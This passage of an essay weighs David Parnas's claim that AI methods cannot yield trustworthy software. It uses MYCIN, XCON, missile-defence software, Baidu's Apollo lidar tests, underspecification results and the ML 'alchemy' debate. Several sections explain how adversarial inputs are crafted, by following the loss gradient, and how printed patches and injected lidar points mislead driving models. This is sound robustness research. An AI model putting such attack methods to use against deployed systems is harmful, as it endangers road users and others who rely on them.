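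Parnas then made a much larger claim, that "the character recognition problem has not been solved". His evidence was the success of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. The claim was out of date when he wrote it. Banks had been reading handwritten cheques with neural networks since the 1990s, and in 2013 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported a network that read the hardest category of Google's own distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. In 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues reported in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* that people solved between 50 and 84 per cent of distorted-text puzzles correctly, a much lower rate than the best published programs achieved.

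The networks succeeded because their developers stopped asking readers for rules and trained on labelled examples. The interviews are therefore good evidence against copying people's explanations, the technique Parnas called AI-2, but not against learned components. If anything, they explain why engineers turned to learned components.

His assessment of neural networks has held up just as poorly. He wrote that they "can perform simple tasks" and that conventional programs are generally more efficient. He also wrote that several experiments, which he doesn't identify, had shown conventional mathematical algorithms outperforming them. Yet in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had to name the object in a photograph, a neural network had already achieved an error rate of 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the best entry built on hand-designed features.

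Weather forecasting is a fairer test because the conventional program solves the equations of physics, as Parnas recommends. Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that their network, GraphCast, was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. The European centre that produces that forecast has run its own learned model alongside it since February 2025. GraphCast still relied partly on physics, since it learned from a record of past weather that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the learned ones did, and accuracy may matter most in those cases. Parnas was wrong about which method performs better overall, but this finding supports his warning that machine-learning algorithms "may fail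 in unusual situations".

### The robot that fetched tools

Parnas describes an assembly line where workers tossed each tool into a box after using it, and human assistants found it again when someone needed it. A top research laboratory, which he does not name, took a contract to replace the assistants with robots. The best vision programs could not find a tool in the heap, so in the end the workers handed each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its location.

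Parnas is the only source for the story, but the difficulty is believable. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, still listed an assembly line under visual control among their goals. They admitted that existing vision systems worked well only in scenes that were "artificially and geometrically clean", with very simple objects and few shadows.

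Parnas concludes that it is wiser to modify the problem than to accept a heuristic solution. This is good engineering advice, but it introduces a new dependency. The robot no longer needs to see, but it now relies on a new piece of domain knowledge, that every tool passes through its grip. If a worker takes a spanner from the box, the robot's memory is wrong. The original problem has also become much easier. Amazon reported in 2025 that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch, could pick about three quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses out of crowded bins, and could call a person when it could not move something.

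### Two programs that Parnas left out

All these stories support Parnas's view, so they can't show how AI-2 programs performed in general. Two famous AI-2 programs, both built from experts' rules, did well under close scrutiny.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had around 500 rules. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 out of 1) that it is a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions, prompted the doctor for the facts its rules needed, and could display the rules behind its advice.

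Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). For each of ten patients with meningitis, they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of eight people at Stanford, ranging from faculty specialists to a medical student. Eight outside experts then judged every prescription without knowing its source, so each source received 80 ratings.

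| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN clearly performed at the specialists' level, though its lead of two ratings means little. It also never failed to cover a treatable infection. But ten patients are far too few to establish safety. A program that failed one patient in four would still have about a one in eighteen chance of treating ten in a row without a failure.

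MYCIN never entered routine use, mainly for reasons other than bad advice. It needed a larger computer than most hospitals could afford, and a consultation could take half an hour of typing. Its rules covered only some infections, and nobody had settled who would be liable for a mistake.

Experts' rules probably worked here, after failing for letters of the alphabet, because doctors learn to identify bacteria from explicit criteria and teach them to students, while nobody learns to recognize a B that way. The Stanford team also ran the program on case after case and corrected the rules, so they weren't relying only on what the specialists had told them.

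The other program, R1, later called XCON, made money. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers as collections of parts, so someone had to check that each order included every necessary cable and cabinet and work out where everything went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote R1, a program of several hundred rules, to do this, and Digital began using it in 1980. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital, in *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), put the net return from XCON and its sister programs at over 40 million dollars a year.

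XCON's success made it hard to maintain. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. Digital was rewriting the program in a new language to keep it manageable. New products kept arriving, and each needed new rules. A rule in such a program can act whenever its conditions hold, so a programmer's new rule may interfere with an old one the programmer has never read.

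If XCON had been safety-critical, engineers would have had to re-examine the evidence that it was dependable every time it changed. Digital could check it less rigorously because a wrong configuration meant a missing cable, which people in the factory or at the customer's site could fix. This fits Parnas's view that AI methods are least risky when a wrong answer is acceptable.

### What the field said about itself

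Some early researchers were frank about their programs' limits. In his 1953 survey *Computers and Automata*, Shannon described game-playing machines that apply principles which hold in most positions, and he said that neither the principles nor the machines were infallible. His own machine for the board game Hex won about 70 per cent of its games against people when it moved first, and he named the endgame as its chief weakness. He also printed a game that Christopher Strachey had played against his own draughts program, with Strachey's comments on the program's moves, including "Bad", "Purposeless" and "Futile".

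In their 1970 proposal, Minsky and Papert rated AI techniques as generally quite advanced, by human standards, on "toy" problems such as puzzles and games. But they acknowledged that programs hardly approached the competence of a small child on anything that required an understanding of space, time or people's desires.

The best-known outside review, James Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), was harsher. Britain's Science Research Council had asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the field. He found that no part of it had made discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, a three-step problem has a thousand possible sequences, but a ten-step problem has ten billion, so a method that works well on the small problem can be useless on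 the larger one. He observed that the programs that did well contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, an approach that later succeeded in XCON.

John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth summer project, replied to Lighthill in a 1974 review. He objected that Lighthill had divided the field into automation, the study of the brain and the building of robots, which left out its real subject, the study of problem solving in its own right. But he conceded that much AI work suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. By this he meant that researchers got a computer to do something new and announced it in a paper, often without a coherent account of how the program worked.

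Drew McDermott (not John McDermott, who built R1) went further in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He complained that programmers would name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead, to see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. He also criticized papers that described a grand design when only a preliminary version had ever run, because later students would assume that the problem was solved. He wrote that "AI as a field is starving for a few carefully documented failures."

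Parnas's two most durable complaints, about misleading demonstrations and unstated limits, were therefore familiar inside the field by the mid-1970s. Both problems have recurred in products whose failures can kill people. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself and claimed in the caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot software, had testified that the car followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers took over during practice runs, and that one car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

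The records company Epic makes a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unlike MYCIN, which passed a blinded trial but was never used on the wards, Epic's program was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before Andrew Wong and colleagues published a study of it in 2021. They checked it against some 38,000 hospital stays. At the alert level they examined, the program missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it ranked them correctly 63 per cent of the time, whereas Epic's own documents had reported 76 to 83 per cent.

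## Why do critics say that AI methods cannot yield trustworthy software?

Parnas claims that AI methods cannot produce software people should trust with anything important, however carefully the developers work. This goes further than a record of failures, which shows only that particular programs were bad or badly tested. He put it most bluntly in the abstract of a keynote to a software engineering conference, writing that AI software "has always been, and always will be, untrustworthy" (Parnas, 2025).

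He has never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his writings since 1985 contain one that fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers of a safety-critical product must know what it will do in every circumstance that might arise.
2. Developers build heuristic and learned programs by trial and error, changing them until they do well on the cases at hand.
3. Developers who work this way cannot say in which other cases the program will fail.
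4. So nobody should rely on such a program where a failure could do serious harm.

Parnas was already criticizing trial and error in his 1985 essays. He wrote that the rules programmers got from experts were inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers added another rule whenever they met a case the existing ones did not cover. This usually produced a program that nobody understood well. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. When he looked closely at such programs, he found that they handled a few obvious cases and that the programmers had left the rest to future researchers.

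Three years later, in *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (1988) called these methods "cut and try" and added that conventional analysis could solve many of the problems people were using them to solve. His argument depends heavily on this second claim, because a warning against a method is much weaker when no other method works.

David Parnas's 2017 column in Communications of the ACM extended his criticism of AI methods to machine learning. He compared a learning program, which improves in small steps from its current state, to a hiker who always walks uphill and may end up on a foothill far below the peak. The program's experience may also be incomplete or biased. Because computers execute their programs without question, he argued, developers should be able to demonstrate that a program behaves correctly in any situation that might arise. They should also document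 where the program applies, he wrote, and a truly trustworthy program warns its users when they go outside those limits.

### The missile-defence dispute

Only one of Parnas's eight essays of 1985 was about AI. The rest dealt with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down. *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) recalls the invitation he received in May 1985 to join a panel, at 1,000 dollars a day, on computing for "battle management". The battle management software would detect a launch, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. Parnas resigned from the panel on 28 June.

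His objections applied however the software was written. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. The war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake, and in his experience military software became reliable only through corrections made during use. He had known programmers to travel by helicopter to Navy ships to make them.

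AI was one of several proposed solutions. Parnas objected that expert systems imitate human experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably identify warheads by looking at objects in ballistic flight.

The panel Parnas had left was more hopeful. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be developed "within the next several years". It agreed with Parnas that software was reaching firm limits of complexity and reliability, so it proposed changing the system the software had to control. If the weapons and sensors worked in loosely coordinated groups, each group would need simpler software, and engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole would perform.

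This did address the problem of testing, but the inference is only safe if the groups fail independently. If they all run the same program with the same wrong assumption about decoys, they will all fail at the same time. Parnas had written in his essays that software designed to survive failures had succeeded only when the failures were predictable, unlikely and independent of one another.

The two sides also judged the system against different goals. Parnas took the President's stated goal literally and asked whether anyone could have extremely high confidence in the system. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect and thought they would be useful if they made a Soviet attack less certain to succeed.

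Supporters of the programme pointed to AT&T's electronic telephone exchanges. The software for these was about as long as the software missile defence would need, and it had worked when the company switched it on, though nobody had tested it from end to end. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found such comparisons unconvincing. It noted that the long-distance telephone system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. It found a significant probability that a missile defence would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war, and defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of its performance. Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel, though the Office alone was responsible for the findings.

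The missile-defence organisation replied that it could test the software adequately, and that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without complete tests. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out who was right.

### When a guess is safe

Parnas does not reject every use of heuristics. In the 2017 column he named two conditions, either of which makes them safe.

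A program may use a heuristic if the specification allows several acceptable answers and the heuristic only chooses among them or orders them for presentation. At the crossroads, for example, either street may safely get the next green light, so the controller can use the time of day to estimate which street has the longer queue. If the estimate is wrong, some drivers wait longer, but other code still prevents two greens at once and keeps all the lights red for a few seconds between greens. If the specification also limits how long an ambulance may wait, however, a run of wrong estimates could break that limit.

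A heuristic is also safe if it only speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. Suppose a railway program has to decide, for each of 30 pairs of trains, which train goes first on a shared track, without causing a conflict anywhere. There are about a billion combinations. The program can use a rule of thumb, such as "let the faster train go first", to choose which to try first, and if those fail, it tries the others. A bad rule wastes time, but it cannot make the program accept a timetable with a conflict or miss a conflict-free one.

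In his 2018 slides, Parnas added that the heuristic must not change the result of the search. A deadline makes this harder to guarantee. At a million combinations a second, the railway program takes up to 18 minutes to try them all. If the dispatcher must have an answer within one minute, whether he gets it depends on how good the guesses are. The system needs a safe fallback, such as holding the trains, for when no answer arrives in time.

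The slides reduce both conditions to one rule, that the correctness of the result must not depend on the heuristic making correct choices. The camera network breaks this rule because "occupied" is the only acceptable answer when a vehicle is in the junction, and no further search can correct a wrong answer.

### The Apollo tests

In *Learning Machine Learning* (Communications of the ACM, December 2018), the computer scientists Ted Lewis and Peter Denning argued that nobody can know that the neural networks doctors and security services use will respond to an unanticipated input without causing a disaster. Training produces an enormous matrix of numbers, and they saw no hope of working out from it how a network would respond. They could only recommend experimenting with the network and extending trust slowly.

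Parnas replied the following February in a letter published in *Between the Lines in the China Region Special Section*, a page of readers' letters in Communications of the ACM. He warned that a trained network may fail on data radically different from its training set. He also argued that conventional software can solve any problem that a neural network can. In one sense this is trivially true, because a network is a long formula that an ordinary program can evaluate, but that program would contain the same unreadable numbers. To support his argument, Parnas needs a conventional program that people can understand and that does the job as well, and nobody has written one for recognising objects in pictures. Lewis and Denning mostly agreed with him, though they noted that a machine had mastered the board game Go by playing against itself for several days, while programmers had spent years on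 IBM's chess computer.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, of Wollongong in Australia, then made the more worrying claim that a learned system can fail even on data extremely similar to its training set (*A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning*, Communications of the ACM, August 2019). Their evidence came from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They had tested the part that finds obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Each frame of lidar data normally contained more than 100,000 points.

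Testers of such software usually have no list of right answers, because someone would have to mark every object in every frame. Zhou and Sun avoided the problem by comparing two runs of the software. A few stray points outside the area where the car can drive, such as dust or an insect might produce, should not stop the software from detecting any obstacle on the road. They ran the software on 1,000 frames picked at random from a recording published by Baidu. Then they added random points outside the drivable area, ran it again and checked whether it reported fewer obstacles.

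With 10 added points, the system detected fewer obstacles in 27 of the 1,000 frames. With 100 points it did so in 121 frames, and with 1,000 points in 335. In one frame, adding only 10 points made the system miss a pedestrian. The researchers later found that a single added point was enough to cause 24 of the 27 failures, and two points were enough for the other three.

Zhou and Sun's method could miss failures. If a real obstacle vanished and a false one appeared elsewhere, the total stayed the same and the test counted as a success. The method could also exaggerate the danger. They had no record of what was really on the road, so some of the vanished obstacles may have been false alarms in the first run. They also did not test the radar or the part of Apollo that tracks objects from frame to frame. The sensor delivers roughly ten frames a second, so a car that misses a pedestrian in one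 frame may detect them in another. The 2.7 per cent is therefore a failure rate for single altered frames and cannot be converted directly into a risk of collision.

It is also unclear which part of the software was at fault. Baidu's engineers confirmed that such a failure might happen and attributed it to deep learning, meaning training a network with many layers. But Baidu describes a filter that uses a map to remove every point outside the drivable area before the network receives the data. If the filter had worked that way, the frozen network would have received the same input in both runs and given the same output. The added points must have affected the result in some other way, and the published tests do not show whether the filter, the network or the connection between them was responsible.

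Parnas objected to any program whose developers don't know precisely how it behaves. He had heard neural network researchers say with apparent pride that their devices sometimes surprised them, and he thought a good engineer would be ashamed of such surprises.

### Why trained networks surprise their makers

One cause is distribution shift. Suppose the crossroads camera misreads one picture in 1,000 in clear weather and one in five in fog. If 1 per cent of the developers' pictures show fog, they will measure an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. In a November when fog covers the crossroads 30 per cent of the time, the rate will be about 6 per cent, twenty times as high, although the network has not changed. The developers could have discovered this by testing the foggy pictures separately, but they could not have tested for something missing from their collection, such as a new kind of electric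 scooter.

Another critic in Communications of the ACM gave an example from translation. Russian marks subject and object with word endings, so a speaker can put the object first. Google Translate relied on word order, as in English, and translated a sentence meaning "Natasha loves Aleksey" as "Aleksey loves Natasha". The rule works for most sentences but reversed the meaning of this unusual one, and a reader could not have detected the error from the English alone.

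Networks are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Lewis and Denning mentioned a network that classified a stop sign correctly until someone changed a few pixels, after which it classified the sign as a speed limit. An attacker with a copy of the network can find such changes using the same kind of calculation that trained it, but adjusting the pixels to increase the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to reduce it.

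Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google explained in 2014 why tiny changes can be enough. Close to a given picture, a network's score for an answer behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels:

score ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of a pixel and wᵢ is its weight. If an attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Suppose there are 100,000 pixels and each weight has size 0.01. Changing every pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would notice, moves the score by 1,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 3. A network that computes a continuous function can therefore cope well with random noise and still surprise its makers by failing when someone chooses the noise.

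In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a problem that can arise without an attacker or a fault in the training pictures. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on the ordinary test. Suppose every vehicle in the developers' pictures casts a shadow. One network might learn to detect vehicles and another to detect shadows, and both would get perfect scores. On an overcast day only the first would work, and which one the city had installed would be a matter of chance.

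To see how much chance matters, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for naming the object in a photograph. The copies had the same design and training pictures, and differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on heavily degraded ones and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation, which measures how much their accuracy varied.

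| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in the average scores reflects distribution shift, and the variation between copies, shown in brackets, reflects underspecification. The ResNet-50 copies had almost identical scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its score on degraded ones. The larger network was far more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still varied much more on degraded photographs than on ordinary ones.

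The same team found the effect in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' accuracy varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and the small number of new pictures (287) does not readily explain the difference. Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to find out which of these copies it had.

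These results affect how long evidence stays valid. If developers retrain a network on the same data with a new random seed, they get a different network, and tests of the old one may not apply to it in unusual conditions. However, D'Amour and colleagues found the differences with tests designed for those conditions, and other developers can do the same, but only for conditions they think to test.

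### Do newer driving models have the same weaknesses?

Many researchers now build "end-to-end" driving models, in which learned components turn sensor data directly into a planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes tests of six such models on camera images with severe random noise, using a method designed to repair the damage by letting the models adapt while in use. On average, the method recovered 36 per cent of the accuracy that the planned paths had lost and reversed 30 per cent of the rise in the collision rate, which left about two thirds of the damage.

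Deliberate attacks also still work. When Zhou and Sun reported the Apollo failures, Baidu's engineers suggested data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training data so that the network learns to cope with such changes. *Off the Rails* (2026) includes a planner trained this way. On a representative drive, it resisted adversarial patches (patterns that an attacker could place in the scene) better than the other planners did, but its performance still fell by 10 per cent. It remained highly vulnerable when attackers altered the camera data directly.

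Some driving models also use language to explain their decisions. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls printed patches a major concern for these models also, and *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that disturbing their sensors exposes fragile reasoning. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) proposes a better way to measure such weaknesses. Its tests change the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, separately and in combination, so that developers can see which changes a model tolerates.

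These results show that distribution shift and adversarial inputs remain problems for current designs, and that fixes have only partly solved them. The results cannot be used to estimate how often a car on the road will crash, because the tests used research models and subjected them to severe noise and attacks.

### How good is the argument?

The experiments support the premise that developers cannot list in advance every case in which a learned program will fail, but the other steps in the argument are weaker.

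Developers can build a program by trial and error and still know exactly what they have built. For example, they could fill in the medical table of 1,024 answers by guessing and then have doctors check every row. The critics' argument therefore also needs the premise that the finished program is too large, or its task too vague, for anyone to check. That premise is true of the camera network today, but it could become false if methods of checking improve. In 1985 Parnas also doubted that anyone could prove more than small programs correct.

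Requiring complete knowledge would rule out far more than AI. In his own essays, Parnas called programming "a trial and error craft" and wrote that companies release software when they stop finding new errors quickly, without knowing that it is correct. He added that the military software in daily use was probably not correct either. By his standard, the telephone network and most of the software in aircraft are untrustworthy too. Parnas accepts this. In his 2025 keynote, "Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software", he proposed rules for all critical software. But people have relied on avionics software for decades with excellent results, so complete knowledge cannot be necessary for dependable service.

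A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. In 1985 Parnas wrote that he trusted rule-based programs even less than badly structured conventional ones, and a similar comparison is reasonable for trained networks. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary code can usually locate the lines responsible, understand why they are wrong and change only those lines. Lewis and Denning gave this as one of Parnas's reasons for preferring skilled programmers to neural networks. Developers who retrain a network to remove a fault may change every parameter, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 show how its behaviour can then shift in conditions that the usual test does not cover. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a learned component, but it doesn't show that the evidence is impossible to get.

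Knowing what a program will do is also useless unless someone knows what it should do. Parnas argued that a proof of missile-defence software would mean little, because nobody could write a specification they had reason to trust. The camera at the crossroads has the same problem, but it comes from the task, so a hand-written program for recognising vehicles would have it too. The city has no provably correct recogniser to choose instead of the network. It can employ a person to watch the junction, or it can change the problem, as Parnas recommends, by burying a metal-detecting wire loop in the road. The loop's behaviour follows from physics, but it may miss a carbon-fibre bicycle. Daniel Berry, who started from Parnas's slides, instead tried to rethink what a specification for a component like the recogniser could be.

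People cannot say in advance when they will fail either, yet every country licenses human drivers. Parnas explains this by arguing that people can use rules of thumb safely because most will not follow a rule when it would lead them to do something stupid. That is often true, although many drivers have followed a navigation device into a closed street. A stronger reason to treat people differently is that their mistakes vary. Two drivers seldom misread the same sign in the same way, but all cars with the same network share its weaknesses, so a printed patch that causes an error in one car can cause it across the whole fleet.

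None of this evidence supports the word "always" in the keynote. If "AI" means heuristic programs, defined as programs that do not always get the right answer, then AI is unreliable by definition, and a program made reliable would no longer count as AI. If "AI" instead covers every program that learns from data, the claim is a prediction about methods that nobody has invented yet, and forty years of failures with other methods cannot establish it.

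A program can be trustworthy even if it is sometimes wrong. Aircraft makers use hydraulic pumps, which also fail, because they know roughly how often the pumps fail and what the aircraft will do when one does. Parnas's best reply to this argument is in his 2017 column, which warns that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people come to depend on them and may not notice a failure. A city that installs a camera to detect vehicles would therefore need to know how often it misses one, and would have to keep checking after drivers had stopped worrying about it.

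## How have machine learning practitioners answered?

In 2019 Daniel Berry asked the AI doctoral students in his graduate seminar at the University of Waterloo what a specification for an AI system looks like. They named general qualities such as correctness and robustness. He then asked one of them how developers decide that a program's scores are good enough. According to Berry, the student answered, "We guess! We just feel it!" Like Parnas, Berry had wanted to hold AI to the same kind of specification as other software. He came to think this was unrealistic and that engineers should write a different kind of specification for AI.

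### A specification made of measurements

A person can understand the instruction "Return only the pictures that contain a stop sign", but nobody can turn it into a rule about pixels, so engineers have nothing precise to verify a program against. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry proposes specifying such a program by a set of measures, the values they must reach, and the context in which people will use the program. In his approach, experts label a set of pictures by hand, and the developers compare the program's output with those labels. The experts' average scores can then serve as the minimum for the program.

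In his example, a program searches 1,000 pictures, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 pictures, and 190 of those contain one.

| | Stop sign | No stop sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 190 hits | 210 false alarms | 400 |
| Not returned | 10 misses | 590 correctly left out | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of stop signs that the program found, here 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. Precision is the share of returned pictures that have a stop sign, here 190 out of 400, or 47.5 per cent.

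Whether these figures are good enough depends on the job. If the program only collects pictures for training another network, people can look through the 400 and throw out the false alarms, which is much quicker than searching all 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check. The car would keep braking for signs that aren't there, and other drivers could run into the back of it.

Berry guesses that people achieve about 99 per cent on both measures, though he says someone needs to test this. If he is right, the program isn't good enough even for collecting pictures, because he requires it to match people's recall. The reviewers see only the 400 pictures it returned, so they can't find the ten it missed.

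Developers can often raise recall by accepting lower precision. Such a network usually scores each picture, and the program returns those that score above a cut-off chosen by the developers. The first and last rows below use invented figures to show what might happen if the developers moved the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Returned | With a stop sign | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 199 | 99.5% | 28.4% |
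| As in Berry's example | 400 | 190 | 95% | 47.5% |
| High | 170 | 150 | 75% | 88.2% |

For life-critical tasks, Berry puts recall first and accepts low precision if high recall requires it. His son's start-up has several programs for medical decisions that are almost as precise as people, but none finds more than half of the cases. Berry suggests running them all and pooling their answers, which may improve recall because the programs tend to find different cases.

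Precision also depends on how common stop signs are, which is another reason to put the context into the specification. In the example, one picture in five has a sign. If only one in a hundred did, and the program made errors at the same rates, its recall would still be 95 per cent but its precision would fall to about 3.5 per cent. The test also has a margin of error. Because it includes only 200 signs, a measured recall of 95 per cent is compatible with a true figure between about 91 and 97 per cent. Berry accepts this and wants engineers to treat "The AI behaves as specified" as a scientific hypothesis and to report how confident they are in it.

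A more serious difficulty is that nobody can tell from an average which signs the program misses. Suppose 12 of the 200 signs have snow on them and all ten misses are among those. Overall recall is still 95 per cent, but on the snowy signs it is 17 per cent. Recall also gives a sign at a quiet junction the same weight as one at a blind crossing. Berry argues that a car whose recall and precision match people's will have no more accidents than a human driver, but this doesn't follow, because the car may make its mistakes in more dangerous places.

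Averages have concealed failures of this kind in real products. Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that most pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021. They also cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that found three major facial-recognition products performed far worse on women of colour.

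Engineers can respond by setting a separate minimum standard for each group or condition. In 2019, Mona Rahimi and colleagues proposed that a specification for a pedestrian detector should list the kinds of pedestrian, including people on scooters and in wheelchairs. Berry could not see how this made the specification easier to verify. The list does at least require developers to collect pictures of people in wheelchairs and count how many the detector misses, but it doesn't protect any group left off it.

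Eunsuk Kang and Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University similarly argue in *tl;dr* (2024) that if people could state precisely what a model should produce, they wouldn't need the model. They add that plenty of conventional software has no precise specification either, and that people judge it by whether it is fit for its purpose. But they think formal specification and proof are worthwhile when a failure would do great harm and no person is supervising. A car that reads stop signs by itself meets both conditions, but nobody can write the specification that the proof would need.

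### Working machines before theory

Many machine learning researchers regard the lack of a theory as normal for a young technology. They argued about this publicly in December 2017 at the field's leading conference, then known as NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting a prize he shared with Ben Recht for an old paper of theirs, said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had collected many tricks that worked but understood few of them.

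Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Telescopes came before a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could prove that training would converge on a solution. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

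Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that alchemical methods were important and that he did not think the problem was a lack of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that others could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted a few days after the speech, the prizewinners called for controlled experiments like those physicists run, instead of "trying things until they work".

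The addendum also discusses cases where training went wrong. In one, a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. The prizewinners conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. They thought two other cases were worse, because adding up the same numbers in a different order could dramatically change the result of training.

Another of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It works very well, and its inventors offered an explanation of why. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt later pointed out that this explanation was speculative and possibly wrong, but other researchers had repeated it as fact. Steinhardt admitted that he had also presented speculation as explanation in a paper of his own.

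LeCun's examples show that useful machines can come before theory, but not that safe ones can. Steam boilers exploded and killed people for decades. In the 1830s, before physicists had completed thermodynamics, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used US government money to burst boilers on purpose and find out why they exploded. Rahimi was asking for this sort of experiment.

A critic named Gilbert raised a different objection in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, saying that earlier engineers built on natural science, so theory already describes how a dam or a telescope of any size will behave. The builders of the first steam engines hardly had such a theory. One of the clearest successes in the study of neural networks also concerns size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes scaling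 laws, in which a network's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computing. If the exponent for computing were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would cut the loss by 11 per cent. Researchers still can't reliably work out the exponent in advance and have to measure it.

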